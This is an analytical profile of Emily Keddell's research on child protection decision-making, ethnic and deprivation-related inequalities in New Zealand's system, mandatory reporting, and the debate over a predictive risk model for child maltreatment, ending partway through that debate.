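# Emily Keddell: career and research on child protection decisions, inequality and predictive risk modelling

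## Who is Emily Keddell, and how did social work practice lead to an academic career?

Emily Keddell is Professor in Social Work at the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, and a registered social worker who worked in child protection before teaching. Keddell studies how social workers decide whether a child is in danger, why different workers and offices reach different decisions in similar cases, and why some social groups have far more contact with the child protection system than others. Outside social work, Keddell is probably better known for criticising predictive risk modelling, which uses patterns in agency records, such as benefit and child protection files, to score how likely a child is to have a later recorded outcome. Agencies create those records during the ordinary steps of a case.

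### How a case moves through the system

A case starts with a report of concern (called a notification in older texts), which tells the state agency that a child has been, or is likely to be, harmed. Reports come from police, schools, health services, charities and relatives. In 2022 the law allowed anyone to report but did not require professionals to do so. Two reviews that followed the killing of five-year-old Malachi Subecz recommended requiring it. Keddell opposed the idea in *Mandatory reporting*, arguing that it overwhelms the system, makes decisions less accurate, raises the threshold for action and widens disparities for Māori. Once a report arrives, a social worker decides whether to close it, refer the family to a support service or look further. The people who made the report may not be told the decision. Community organisations told Keddell and colleagues that delay or silence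 was not uncommon even in high-risk cases, according to a University of Otago news release on the study.

If the agency looks further, a social worker visits the family, talks to the child and gathers information from people such as teachers and doctors. Bowden's (2019) master's thesis on these first meetings, *Social Work Encounters of the First Kind*, treats them as critical because any later relationship builds on them. The investigation ends with a finding on whether abuse or neglect occurred, and a finding that it did is called substantiation. The agency then decides separately what to do. Manion and Renwick examined nearly a thousand case files from 2003/04 to learn why so many investigated cases closed with no further statutory intervention. The number of investigations is therefore a poor guide to how many families the state went on to deal with.

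When a social worker believes that a child needs care or protection, a coordinator convenes a family group conference, a process New Zealand invented and made law in the Children, Young Persons, and Their Families Act 1989. Parents, wider family or whānau (Māori for family, including extended family) and professionals meet. The professionals explain their concerns, and the family then has time alone to draw up a plan. If they can't agree on a plan, or the plan fails, the agency can ask the Family Court for orders, including custody. It can also seek an urgent order before any conference. If a child is removed, they go to live with relatives or foster carers, for a period that can range from days to permanently. When Keddell trained and began to publish, the 1989 Act allowed removal only when a child was at serious risk of harm.

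For most of that time the state agency was Child, Youth and Family, a separate department from 1999 and part of the Ministry of Social Development from 2006. In 2015 the government appointed an expert panel to review it, and in April 2017 a new ministry, Oranga Tamariki, replaced it. The ministry opened as the Ministry for Vulnerable Children, and the government that took office later that year dropped "vulnerable" from the name. Keddell had doubts about the reform from the start. *Review shows child protection services need further work* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reported that a commentary for the Policy Observatory at Auckland University of Technology urged the government to move from "economically oriented" aims to "socially oriented" ones and to make family wellbeing the goal.

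### From practice to a chair

Before teaching, Keddell worked in child protection, residential care for children and family support, according to her University of Otago staff profile. The profile doesn't say where or when she held these jobs, and neither does the rest of the public record. More detail would help because the three jobs involve working with families at different stages. A child protection worker may have to recommend removing a child, residential staff look after children living away from home, and a family support worker usually tries to prevent removal.

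Keddell has a BA, a master's in consumer and applied sciences (MCApSc), a postgraduate diploma (PGDipSocSc) and a PhD, all from Otago. Keddell began teaching there in 2005, eight years before completing the doctorate, and has taught child and family social work, practice theories and skills, and child protection decision-making. The exact promotion dates are unclear, but Keddell was a senior lecturer in June 2017 and still one in April 2018, when Medical Xpress' *Research shows child welfare social workers lack consistency when helping at-risk children* (2018) reported an early result on differing perceptions of risk. The university's release on the community organisations study, which came out in 2024, lists Keddell as an associate professor. In October 2025, Keddell gave an inaugural professorial lecture, the public lecture that marks a promotion to a chair, titled "Alternative futures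 in child protection: With and beyond the state". Keddell pursued the same interest in a 2025 chapter on abolition and decolonisation in child protection and a 2026 article on decision-making partnerships between the state and communities.

Keddell belongs to the editorial collective of the *Aotearoa New Zealand Social Work* journal, is an associate editor of *Qualitative Social Work* and sits on the editorial board of *Practice*. Keddell also co-edited *The Sage Handbook of Decision Making, Assessment and Risk in Social Work* (2023) with six others, and *Born into Care* (2026), on the removal of babies at birth, with four others. Keddell was a founding member of the Re-Imagining Social Work blog collective and is an associate member of the Child Poverty Action Group. Keddell has also written for non-academic readers, publishing five opinion pieces in the *Otago Daily Times* in 2012 alone,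 two of them with child poverty in the headline.

Keddell's first publications were about ethnic identity, a subject that also matters in child protection. "Pavlova and pineapple pie" (2006) examined what shapes the identity of people who are both Samoan and Pākehā (New Zealanders of European descent). A related piece in 2009 discussed multiple ethnicities and narrative practice, a style of social work that attends to the stories people tell about themselves. Between the two, in 2007, Keddell wrote about cultural identity in the 1989 Act. Under the Act, social workers had to protect a child's ties to family, whānau and tribe, which assumes that someone can identify the child's ties and culture. The answer is not obvious for a child with a Samoan father and a Pākehā mother, but a social worker choosing a foster home still has to decide. Keddell was still writing about multiple ethnicities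 and child protection in a 2018 chapter, and on the university profile still invites research students who want to study how people "construct ethnic identities from multiple options".

### *Beyond care versus control*

Keddell's doctoral thesis, *Beyond care versus control*, completed in 2013, applied a similar way of thinking to social workers' decisions. It examined the discourses they draw on and the effects of those discourses. A discourse here is a shared way of talking that makes some explanations and choices seem natural and others odd. Keddell took a social constructionist view, in which people give the facts of a case their meaning. For example, a worker who learns that a mother missed two appointments has to decide whether the reason was evasion, depression or the lack of a car, and the ideas available in the office shape the answer. Keddell compared the worker's position to deciding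 whether to jump from the listing *Titanic*, with little time, incomplete knowledge and possibly terrible results either way.

Keddell did the research at a non-governmental agency, probably the Open Home Foundation, a foster care and family support charity, or one close to it. Keddell had written a 47-page report on decision-making in child protection for the foundation in 2010, and presented a study of practice to its managers in 2013. The research was qualitative and used the critical incident technique, in which the interviewer asks about a particular event instead of general opinions. Keddell asked social workers to describe cases they felt "pleased with" and to explain their reasoning at each decision. Keddell also asked the parents in these cases what they thought of the decisions, which is less common, and could then compare the two accounts. Official inquiries into child protection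 mostly start from a death, but Keddell wanted to know how workers reason when they think it has gone well.

The main finding is that the workers had a mental ranking of outcomes. Working with the family so that the child could stay at home came first and permanent removal came last, with less drastic separations in between. The ranking was based on a preference for what Keddell calls family maintenance, keeping children with their families. *Weighing it up* (Keddell, 2014), an article on this part of the research, traced the preference to legal, moral, psychological and Māori cultural ideas. It also found that workers defined family broadly enough to include people with no legal tie to the child. The preference did not settle cases by itself, and workers talked of weighing the harm a child might suffer at home against the harm of removal.

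Several other ideas also affected a family's place in the ranking. Workers understood harm mainly as psychological harm. They thought of a child's best interests in terms of relationships, and interpreted behaviour using attachment theory, which describes children's bonds with their carers. If a child was distressed at separation, workers tended to favour keeping the current arrangement stable, whether the child was living with the parents or, by then, in a foster home. Workers also believed that parents could change, looked for exceptions, the times when a parent had coped, and blamed parents less than one might expect.

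The agency used a Māori practice model and Signs of Safety, an approach that Andrew Turnell and Steve Edwards developed in Western Australia in the 1990s. Foundations' *Signs of Safety* (2025) describes its basic form, in which the worker and the family fill in a sheet with three columns: what we are worried about, what is working well and what needs to happen. Everyone then rates the child's safety from 0 to 10 and explains the rating. Ten means that everything the child needs to be safe is happening, and zero means that the child can no longer live at home. If a grandmother says seven and a social worker says three, they can discuss why their ratings differ.

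Keddell valued Signs of Safety for where it drew the line between a parent's authority and the worker's. The workers held to a principle of respect for persons, which gave parents a right to run their own lives until a child's right to protection overrode it. Signs of Safety required workers to say exactly what they counted as harm, which helped them decide when to use their power. Suppose the worry is that a father drinks while looking after a toddler. He might propose that his sister has the child on Friday nights, and his plan may well be better than the worker's. But he cannot decide that the drinking is no concern. Keddell later described the approach in terms borrowed from the sociologist Basil Bernstein. It is "appreciative" in letting parents help define problems and solutions, and "corrective" about the bottom-line concerns that must be resolved before the case can close. It also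 offers parents a role they can accept, as people who will be competent parents in future.

This explains the title. Social work theorists often set care against control, or empowerment against surveillance, and ask which one a practice really is. Keddell concluded that the same relationships involved both, and had to, because workers have obligations to the child and to the parent. Workers watched the families for signs of danger throughout, and generally judged the danger to be lower as parents became less defensive. Her conclusion seems right to me. Too simple an opposition would have hidden the overlap, and the interviews with parents support her conclusion in a way that interviews with workers alone could not.

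Keddell published two articles before the thesis. The first, in the *British Journal of Social Work* in 2011, found that the workers valued keeping families together, explained family problems in ways that avoided blame, and saw the parents as honest and able to change. Keddell proposed that this view of parents helped the relationship withstand the strain of monitoring. The second, in *Qualitative Social Work* in 2012, was subtitled "managing 'risk' through relationship" and examined the return of children from foster care to their original families. These cases are a hard test of the preference for keeping families together because the state has already judged the home unsafe once.

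In a later article from the same line of research, *Constructing Parental Problems* (2016), Keddell paired each worker's account with the parent's and found that both pointed to mental illness and lack of support to explain what had gone wrong. A parent could say that the illness, and not the "authentic self", had caused the harm. This let both sides admit that a child had suffered without wrecking their relationship. But these explanations left out poverty and domestic violence, which sometimes made parents look more responsible than they were. Keddell had raised the same concern in the thesis, arguing that the workers' close focus on the family obscured class and gender.

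The choice of cases limits these findings. Workers picked cases that pleased them, and they are more likely to be pleased with a parent who cooperates. Trust may have produced cooperation, as Keddell suggests, or cooperative parents may have earned trust. We can't tell which from the interviews, because they didn't cover cases that went badly. A worker's satisfaction also doesn't establish that a child was safe. Foundations makes the same point about Signs of Safety in general, that people who experience it often like it, but this doesn't prove that it makes children safer or reduces entries to care. The studies its reviewers found by June 2018 differed too much to pool. The agency was also unusual, as Keddell acknowledged, because it acted as a buffer between families and the harsher parts of state policy.

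The thesis is best read as a close account of how one group of workers reasoned when, in their own view, things went well. It could not show how a different worker or office would have handled the same family. Keddell needed other methods and a collaborator, Ian Hyslop of the University of Auckland, to study that. In *I'm in two minds about it*, Keddell and Hyslop (2019) asked practitioners about difficult decisions as well as simple ones.

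## What has Keddell's research found about child protection decisions and inequality?

Keddell and Hyslop studied how decisions differ between workers and offices, which they called decision variability. Some variation is sensible because families differ. But if two children face the same danger and only one gets protection, the system has failed the other. Keddell later studied the unequal contact with the system among children who are poor, Māori or Pasifika (of Pacific Island descent).

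### One family, 67 opinions

In 2015 and 2016 Keddell and Hyslop gave 67 practitioners the same case about an invented family. Of these practitioners, 46 worked for Child, Youth and Family and 21 for non-governmental organisations (NGOs). They read the case online in four stages, each adding detail and cause for concern. By the end they knew about domestic violence, money trouble, the mother's mental health diagnosis and the children's disclosures of physical abuse. At each stage they rated the children's risk and safety and chose what to do.

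Participants disagreed most when they had the least information. After the first stage, 33% thought the agency should substantiate abuse and 44% thought it should not. Their opinions became more similar as they received more evidence, but they never fully agreed. This matters because many real reports, like the first stage, contain a vague worry and little detail.

Risk ratings also differed widely by employer. At stage two, 71% of NGO workers rated the risk as substantial, against 35% of statutory workers. According to a University of Otago release, this can turn families into "hot potatoes", too risky for the NGOs and not risky enough for the state.

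Practitioners mostly agreed on what was wrong in the family and why, but differed on how serious it was and when the state should act. One respondent gave the example of a smack with a wooden spoon, which one worker might dismiss because a grandmother used to do it, while a colleague would call it abuse. More theoretical training probably wouldn't resolve these differences, and Keddell and Hyslop suggested that workers and offices discuss shared case examples instead. The sample was small, and a written case leaves out the home visit and discussion with a supervisor.

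The survey also contained an experiment in which half the practitioners read that the family was Māori and half that it was Pākehā, with everything else identical. Keddell and Hyslop, in *Ethnic inequalities in child welfare* (2019), found that practitioners saw the Māori family as higher risk and made more decisions about it. The gap was widest at stage two, where it was nearly half a standard deviation, a moderate effect (Cohen's d was 0.484 for risk and 0.487 for safety). The p-value was 0.06, meaning that if ethnicity made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about six times in a hundred, while researchers usually want fewer than five.

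It is unclear when the bias appears. In their first analysis, in 2016, Keddell and Hyslop found little difference at stage two. The significant difference came at stage four, in how close practitioners felt to the legal threshold for intervening. In *Mechanisms of Inequity* (2022), a conceptual article on the causes of unequal contact, Keddell follows the earlier analysis and proposes that bias matters most near a threshold. The analyses partly concern different measures, but settling when the bias appears would take a bigger sample.

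The differences in action are also hard to interpret. At stage four, 48% of statutory workers given the Māori version would have interviewed the children, compared with 24% of those given the Pākehā version, but the group was so small that this means about eleven people against five. Statutory workers were also twice as likely to call a whānau meeting for the Māori family, which could be bias or good practice. In their written answers, participants explained both families' problems in similar ways and did not connect the Māori family's troubles with the structural disadvantages Māori face. Keddell and Hyslop concluded that unconscious bias and a "colour blind" approach might both contribute to unequal outcomes.

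### Three offices

For the second phase, in December 2016, Keddell and Hyslop visited three of the agency's 58 offices, where they interviewed 26 practitioners and held focus groups with 25 participants. Staff found it easy to turn away a budgeting problem or to accept the case of a child with a broken arm and a black eye. They found it harder to decide cases between these extremes, such as emotional abuse, exposure to domestic violence, or a parent with an intellectual disability whose future ability nobody could predict. For example, if a school was worried about a stressed sole parent who was "not coping", Keddell and Hyslop found that the regional office would assess the family, while the other two would probably close the case.

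*Networked Decisions* (2020), the main article from these interviews, attributes such differences to several influences acting together. The child's age, the type of abuse, the family's recorded history and the parents' apparent compliance all mattered. So did the office's workload and resources, its manager's idea of an acceptable case and its commitment to keeping families together. Keddell and Hyslop built on the decision-making ecology, a framework that groups influences by whether they come from the case, the worker, the organisation or the outside world. They extended it by tracing how these influences interact.

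Offices differed in how they "formed a belief" that a child needed protection. In some, one social worker formed the belief and then argued for it before a supervisor, while in others a group met to decide. Staff thought the group was more rigorous and consistent, but it took longer, so it was hardest for the busiest offices to use. The availability of foster placements also affected decisions. A child with a willing relative might enter care, while a child with greater mental health needs stayed at home because no placement was available. Assessment tools influenced decisions less than one might expect, and staff often used them just to record a decision they had already made.

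These are workers' accounts of why decisions differ, and Keddell and Hyslop did not check them against case outcomes. The Office of the Chief Social Worker chose the three offices and left out any with known problems, so the study may understate the variation. Keddell and Hyslop thought that workers and offices might explain less of the difference in outcomes than wider social inequality does.

### Deprivation and the "inverse intervention law"

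British researchers had already described two patterns, which the Nuffield Foundation's *The social gradient in CSC* (2021) defines for England. A social gradient means that the more deprived a child is, the more likely the child is to enter the system. The inverse intervention law predicts that children on a poor street in a prosperous region are more likely to enter care than children on an equally poor street in a poor region. Bywaters, Brady, Sparks and colleagues used this law in *Exploring inequities in child welfare and protective services* (2015) to show how multiple factors combine to produce intervention rates.

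Keddell looked for both patterns in New Zealand with Gabrielle Davie and Dave Barson, in a study published in 2019. They used the Integrated Data Infrastructure, a Statistics New Zealand database that links anonymised records about individuals from many agencies. The sample was every child under 17 living in the country in 2013/14, or 1,016,928 children, of whom 13,851 had at least one substantiated finding of abuse or neglect. The researchers ranked each child's small area on a national deprivation index. Davie, Keddell and Barson (2020), in *Child Protection Inequalities in New Zealand*, compared the most deprived fifth of areas with the least deprived fifth:

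| Outcome | Rate in most deprived fifth, relative to least deprived | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | 13.1 times | 12.0 to 14.4 |
| Family group conference | 18.0 times | 15.4 to 20.8 |
| Placement in foster care | 6.5 times | 5.6 to 7.6 |

Keddell told the University of Otago (2019) that the equivalent ratio for foster care in England was nearly three. Keddell expected some people to reply that everyone knows poor families have more contact with the system, but said the surprise was how steeply and consistently the chance of contact rose with each step of deprivation.

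Few children in better-off areas have a substantiated finding, but the table implies that, relative to the number of findings, about twice as many enter foster care there as in the poorest areas. Perhaps the agency hears only about the more serious cases in better-off areas.

The inverse intervention law held only in part. Among children in similarly deprived small areas, the placement rate was almost twice as high in less deprived regions, but the evidence for the other two outcomes was weaker. Offices in prosperous regions may have more staff and time, and so draw in more families. They may also be quicker to remove children, or poorer regions may have better preventive services. The study could not establish which explanation was correct. It measured neighbourhood deprivation, and its data recorded the agency's decisions rather than how much harm children suffered.

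Deprivation also doesn't account for all of the ethnic difference. *Mechanisms of Inequity* gives placement rates of 851 per 100,000 for Māori children and 616 for Pākehā children in the most deprived areas, compared with 350 and 78 in the least deprived. The gap is proportionally much wider in affluent areas, where poverty is the least plausible explanation.

In 2024, Keddell, Davie, Tautala Aiono-Faletolu and Len Cook published a study led by Jesse Kokaua of Otago's Centre for Pacific Health, which covered nearly 800,000 children in 2019 and 2020. The University of Otago reported that Pasifika children were three times as likely as children who were neither Māori nor Pasifika to have a substantiated finding, and twice as likely to enter care. After the researchers controlled for demographic factors, Pasifika children were still twice as likely to have a substantiated finding and 1.25 times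 as likely to enter care.

Within that average, children recorded only as Pasifika had half the placement rate of the comparison group, while those also recorded with another ethnicity, who are the majority, had a higher rate. In the least deprived areas, the Pasifika-only group had the highest rates of substantiation and family group conferences. Keddell suggested that Pasifika families might face more racism in affluent areas, or that offices in poorer areas might have more Pasifika social workers. Both are guesses, but they could be tested. A single "Pasifika" category would have hidden the difference between the two groups, which is a practical reason for Keddell's long interest in multiple ethnicities.

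### Unequal need or biased decisions?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such figures. Some explain them by "risk" or "need", arguing that poverty and the effects of colonisation put families under strain, so more children come to harm and the system responds to a real difference. Others explain them by "bias", arguing that professionals watch poor and Māori families more closely and judge them more harshly. The answer matters for policy because better incomes and housing would address need, while better decisions would address bias.

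AUT's *Ethnic disparities in child protection* (2019) describes a study that followed almost 60,000 children from birth to 18. Among Māori children, 42.2% were reported to the child protection agency, 20.4% had a substantiated finding and 7.1% were placed away from home.

The best evidence here for the need view comes from Oranga Tamariki's own report, *Factors Associated with Disparities Experienced by Tamariki Māori* (2020), which compared Māori children with children of European and other ethnicities. In the three years to March 2017, Māori children were 3.4 times as likely to have a first report of concern. After the analysts controlled for parental income, neighbourhood deprivation and other characteristics of parents and children, the ratio fell to 1.2. Most of the gap is therefore associated with measurable differences in families' circumstances.

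This doesn't mean that bias is small. The controls included the parents' own history with child protection and their recent involvement with Corrections, the prison and probation service. If past bias helped to create those records, controlling for them also removes some of the bias the analysis was meant to find. Oranga Tamariki acknowledged that it couldn't fully separate ethnicity from the other factors. I think the more useful result is that most of the disparity in these first contacts was already there when the report arrived. After a first report, Māori children were only 1.1 times as likely to go on to a first investigation, even before any controls.

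Keddell accepts both explanations in the dispute and adds a third, which *Mechanisms of Inequity* calls instrumental bias. It works through an agency's structures, concepts and shortcuts, and can disadvantage a group even if no individual worker is prejudiced. For example, practitioners told Keddell and Hyslop about "famous families", often Māori, whose surname alone could prompt a stronger response. The agency had investigated earlier generations of these families, and the thick files that resulted made the next report look worse.

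Family violence guidance can have a similar effect. Workers may measure "cumulative harm" by police callouts, and treat a mother's cooperation with police as a sign that her children are safe. But a Māori mother may have good reason to distrust the police, and leaving a violent partner can increase the danger. If she stays silent, a worker may conclude that she is failing to protect her children.

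In 2019 the rate of family violence reports for Māori was 8.5 times the rate for people who were neither Māori nor Pacific, but Māori women had only about three times the odds of injury from a partner. Keddell infers that more violence alone can't explain the disparity in reports. I don't think the comparison is strong enough to support that inference, because the injury figure appears to adjust for socioeconomic status and the report figure does not, and the comparison groups also differ. Keddell concedes another possibility, that the agency was accepting only more severe cases by 2019.

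Instrumental bias is a useful idea because it identifies something reformers can change besides workers' attitudes. But the article does not estimate how much of the disparity instrumental bias causes, and some of its examples are less clear than others. A long case history, for example, can reflect years of surveillance, danger, or both. Keddell's criticism that workers sometimes rely on the file instead of an up-to-date assessment is easier to defend.

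### Babies and the Waitangi Tribunal

The most contested decisions concern newborns. In *Harm, care and babies* (2019), Keddell found that the number of children in care had risen even though hospital admissions for physical abuse and accepted reports of concern had fallen. This is hard to explain by need alone, although the number in care also depends on how long children stay. The same year, Oranga Tamariki tried to take a newborn from a Māori mother in a Hawke's Bay hospital, and the public reaction led to a series of inquiries.

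Keddell worked with Kerri Cleaver, a Kāi Tahu social work academic at the University of Canterbury, and Luke Fitzmaurice to study how such removals could be prevented. Their 2021 article drew on the perspectives of community-based practitioners and distinguished legitimate from illegitimate factors in removal. A 2023 article, a collective case study, added mothers' experiences. The two articles complement the office interviews, in which the agency's staff explained its decisions. They are suited to showing how families and their supporters avoid a removal, but can't measure how many removals were avoidable.

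In 2020 Keddell and Cleaver gave joint written evidence to the Waitangi Tribunal, which investigates Māori claims that the Crown has breached the Treaty of Waitangi. Keddell later drew on this evidence to define instrumental bias and to criticise New Zealand's "notify-investigate" model, on the grounds that it forces workers to decide quickly, with vague definitions and little information. The Tribunal published its findings in *He Paharakeke, he Rito Whakakikinga Wharuarua* (2021). By Keddell's account, the Tribunal also reached a "both/and" conclusion, tracing the disparities to colonisation and poverty as well as to the agency's own failings. In June 2022 Keddell and Hyslop appeared before the Abuse in Care Royal Commission of Inquiry.

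The number of Māori children entering care halved between 2017 and 2020. Keddell has linked this fall to the inquiries and to calls to decolonise the system. The link is plausible, but their effect is hard to separate from that of other changes in policy and practice. The total number of children in care fell much less, from 6,316 to 5,945. In the title of their chapter in *Born into Care* (2026), Cleaver and Keddell call reducing the number of babies entering care an "ongoing challenge". They also co-direct Social Justice and Child Protection Aotearoa, a research network hosted at Otago, with Hyslop and Shayne Walker.

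### Reporting, and who decides

Keddell's opposition to mandatory reporting follows from this research. There is a straightforward case for a legal duty to report. Malachi Subecz died after his early childhood centre did not make a report. A duty would make it harder for professionals to talk themselves out of reporting, and might bring together information that means little in isolation.

Keddell replied that professionals usually recognise the signs of abuse, but don't report them because they don't know the agency's threshold or because it ignored their earlier reports. The law already required organisations working with children to have a reporting policy, and Keddell proposed a clear agreement on what to report and what would happen next. Keddell's evidence included Australian figures from 2002. The authorities substantiated 21% of reports in New South Wales, where reporting was mandatory,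 and 44% in Western Australia, where it was not.

These percentages show that compulsory reporting brings in more weak cases, but not that it finds fewer abused children, because 21% of 10,000 reports is more than 44% of 2,000. Keddell argues that the extra reports make serious cases harder to spot, and that is the claim that needs evidence. The argument about Māori also has a gap. Keddell expected bias to affect low-risk reports most, but *Mechanisms of Inequity*, from the same year, reports that practitioners showed little ethnic difference when concern was low. The argument about workload and lost trust seems stronger to me.

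In *Shifting Power at the Front Door*, Keddell, Rudolph, Walker and colleagues (2026) evaluated an alternative in a small northern city. Tai Timu Tai Pari, a collective of Māori community agencies, meets Oranga Tamariki staff several times a week in a meeting they call the tēpu (table). After the national intake centre screens reports, the group decides by consensus whether the state or a community organisation should respond, using Oranga Tamariki's records and what the community workers know of the whānau. If a community worker visits and finds something more serious, the group can reconsider the case without a new report. Families whose cases Oranga Tamariki would once have closed can now get help.

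The researchers spoke to 22 participants in interviews and a focus group. Participants said the table worked because of trust between the organisations, regular attendance and a respected community facilitator. They disagreed most about moderate risk. Community workers thought some cases too dangerous to take on without legal powers, while agency staff thought the same cases fell below their threshold. Keddell and Hyslop had found the same gap between NGO and statutory workers in the survey almost ten years earlier, so meeting around a table has not removed it. Community leaders also complained that in some weeks only around ten reports reached them, although the area had nearly 50 a week, or about 2,500 a year.

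Only one of the 22 participants was a family member, despite repeated efforts to recruit more. Tai Timu Tai Pari had invited the evaluation, and some people were both researchers and participants. This suits a project meant to improve a service, but it makes the evaluation less independent. The article reports no figures on whether children were safer or fewer entered care. In another area, where the Waikato-Tainui tribe has a partnership with the agency, the number of children in care fell by 51% between 2019 and mid-2024. That is encouraging, but entries to care were also falling nationally for part of that period. By the time of the evaluation, the government had cut community funding and repealed section 7AA, the part of the law that supported partnerships with Māori and required the agency to report on disparities. Reports and entries to care had begun to rise again.

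## How did Keddell come to write about predictive risk modelling?

In 2012 Keddell wrote newspaper articles about child poverty and the surveillance of parents. That October the government published its White Paper for Vulnerable Children, which brought the two subjects together. Among other reforms, it proposed using predictive risk modelling to score children's risk of abuse.

The proposal surprised some people, including members of a 2009 government forum on child abuse, who thought it had "come out of left field". A Green Paper in July 2011 had asked the public 43 questions and drawn almost 10,000 responses. In *Not on My Watch!*, a thesis on the episode, Ballantyne (2021) found no direct reference to predictive modelling in the Green Paper, though Keddell later traced the idea to it. The White Paper made the model conditional on a feasibility study and a trial. The ministry's *Final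 report on feasibility of using predictive risk modelling* (2014) gives the model's aim as helping professionals identify children at risk so that services could step in early. No other country was using such a model for this purpose.

### The model and its numbers

The Ministry of Social Development commissioned the model from a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, an economist at the University of Auckland. *Vulnerable Children* (Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues, 2012) reported the first results a month before the White Paper came out. The ministry gave the team anonymised benefit and child protection records on 57,986 children born between January 2003 and June 2006. All of them had been included in a parent's or carer's main benefit before the age of two, as about a third of New Zealand children were.

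The team wanted to predict whether a child would have a substantiated finding of neglect or of emotional, physical or sexual abuse by age five. They built 224 variables from the records, such as the mother's age, the time she had spent on an unemployment benefit, her partner's criminal record and whether the agency had recorded abuse in her own childhood. A stepwise probit regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome and discards variables that add little, kept 132 of them. The team fitted the model on a random 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%.

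The computer would calculate a new score whenever a benefit "spell" began, such as when a parent made a claim or a new partner joined the household. So a child's score could rise sharply if the mother's new partner had a history of neglect. Vaithianathan, Maloney and colleagues (2013), in *Children in the Public Benefit System at Risk of Maltreatment*, found that 47.8% of children in the top risk decile later had a substantiated finding, compared with 1.7% in the bottom decile.

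The team summarised the model's performance using the area under the ROC curve, which was 76%. This means that if you picked one spell at random where the child later had a finding and another where the child did not, the model would give the first a higher score about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Separate models for each kind of abuse did best on neglect (79%) and worst on physical or sexual abuse (68%), which is probably what most people imagine when they hear that a computer can predict child abuse.

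The team considered offering a service to families in the top two deciles. It would be natural to assume that these contain 200 of every 1,000 children, but the deciles rank spells, and children at high risk tend to have more spells. The top two deciles contain only about 159 of every 1,000 children in the benefit records. The 2013 figures imply the following results:

| Per 1,000 children in the benefit records | Later finding by age five | No finding | Total |
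|---|---|---|---|
| Top two deciles | 59 | 100 | 159 |
| Other deciles | 74 | 767 | 841 |
| Total | 133 | 867 | 1,000 |

Of the flagged children, 37% later had a substantiated finding and 63% were false positives. The model flagged 44% of the cases in the benefit records and missed the rest. The flagged children also accounted for 37% of all substantiated cases in the country, a separate measure that includes families who never claimed a benefit. They made up only 5% of the country's children, so the model did identify a group whose risk was much higher than average.

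### Keddell's objections and the replies

Vaithianathan and colleagues recommended a full ethical evaluation before anyone used the model. The ministry commissioned one from Tim Dare, a philosopher at Auckland who was also a member of the modelling team. In *Predictive Risk Modelling and Child Maltreatment*, Dare (2013) concluded that the model was ethically justified if the government addressed 17 recommendations. He took the model's predictive power as given and did not check the statistics. Archard (2013), an outside referee for the review, thought its conclusion was warranted on the limited grounds it covered.

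Keddell gave a conference paper on predictive modelling in October 2013, a month after Dare finished the review. The resulting article appeared online in *Critical Social Policy* in July 2014 and in print in 2015. In its title, she asked whether the model was "child abuse prevention or neo-liberal tool". Dare had already anticipated most of the article's objections in the review.

Keddell's first objection was that the model used people's information without their consent. Parents had given the information to claim a benefit, and the state would now use it to judge whether they might harm their children. Dare replied that a parent's right to privacy can conflict with a child's right to protection, and that neither automatically overrides the other. Dare's main safeguard was to make any service voluntary. This is a sensible limit, but it gives families a choice only after the computer has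 scored them. The modelling team also asked, but did not answer, whether an agency should watch a family more closely if the family had a high score and refused help. If agencies did this, the service would no longer really be voluntary.

Dare largely agreed with Keddell about stigma. People on benefits already faced much discrimination, and Dare accepted that labelling them as potential abusers could isolate them further and even make abuse more likely. The review recommended giving scores only to senior, trained staff and reminding them that most flagged families would never maltreat a child. Dare also pointed out that social workers already stigmatise families and make mistakes, so the fair comparison is with current practice. Knowing that a family is in the top decile might lead a worker to see danger everywhere, or it might correct the worker's prejudices. Both are plausible, and the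 review had no trial to show which would happen.

The modelling team did not publish the weight of each variable, partly because they feared that people would interpret the weights through existing stereotypes. The fear was reasonable, but without the weights, parents and outside critics could not see what raised a score. The same report recommended that families get help to understand and appeal against the process.

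Keddell also questioned treatability, meaning whether anyone could help the families the model identified. Vaithianathan and colleagues used the example of the Nurse Family Partnership, an American home-visiting programme that had cut substantiated maltreatment from 54% to 29% in one study, a fall of 46%. They assumed the same fall in New Zealand and estimated that giving the programme to the top two deciles would cost NZ$48,000 for each finding of maltreatment avoided.

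That figure depends on doubtful assumptions. The American programme serves first-time mothers, while the main carers in the New Zealand data already had almost one older child on average. The cost of $8,210 per child matches a nurse's salary divided by the number of visits, with nothing for travel, supervision or offices. If the programme cut findings by 10% instead of 46%, the cost per finding avoided would be about $222,000. The team called the calculation "back of the envelope" and meant it only as an illustration. Dare likewise said the benefits depended on effective services being available, and warned that some of the highest-risk families might not be receptive. On this point, Keddell and the model's supporters disagreed more about how far to proceed before the evidence was available than about the evidence itself.

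The broadest objection was that the model individualises social problems by treating abuse as something to find inside particular families, which draws attention away from poverty, bad housing and the lack of drug treatment. Keddell had made a similar point about social workers in the thesis, and later argued that the government should ask how to reduce the known causes of abuse rather than how to identify future abusers. The table gives this some support, since more than half the cases fall outside the top two deciles.

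Dare answered that New Zealand already offered every family child health visits, which had not solved the problem, and that intensive help for everyone would be expensive and intrusive. This answer mostly compares targeted services with universal ones. Keddell's alternative also included less poverty, which Dare mentions but does not discuss further. However, a government that reduces poverty may still need to decide which families a nurse should visit this year. Dare recommended keeping universal services alongside the model. Irene de Haan, the social work lecturer on the team, also presented the model as part of "proportionate universalism", according to a conference abstract from husITa, an association for technology in human services. This means helping everyone but giving more to those with greater need.

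Keddell still accepted in the article that the government could use the model at population level, or for individual families who consented. For example, officials could use the scores to decide which towns needed more family support, without telling a social worker that a particular mother was high risk. This would avoid much of the stigma, but the team would lose the early warning about individual children that it wanted. Some of the families who most distrust the state would probably refuse consent.

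### The blog post and the halted trial

The government included predictive modelling in the remit of its review of Child, Youth and Family, announced in April 2015. By then the ministry had become cautious. In May, according to Reimagining Social Work's *Children at risk and the ethics of predictive risk assessment*, Vaithianathan complained that the ministry had decided not to use the tool as intended, and called this unethical. Vaithianathan argued that the earlier someone works with a family, the less its problems accumulate.

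In June, Keddell replied to the renewed interest with a post on Reimagining Social Work, the blog Keddell had helped to found. The post was for a wider audience than the article and was more combative, especially about accuracy. Keddell described the model as 48% accurate in the top decile and 37% over the top two deciles, and asked readers to imagine boarding a plane with a 48% chance of reaching its destination.

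The comparison with planes is memorable but unfair. Planes nearly always arrive, so a 48% arrival rate would be a disaster, but substantiated abuse is much less common. About 13% of children in the benefit records would later have a finding of abuse, as would 5.4% of all New Zealand children. The top decile's 48% is more than three times the first figure and almost nine times the second. A closer comparison is with a forecaster whose predictions of rain are right 48% of the time in a town where it rains on 13% of days. Those predictions would be useful but uncertain.

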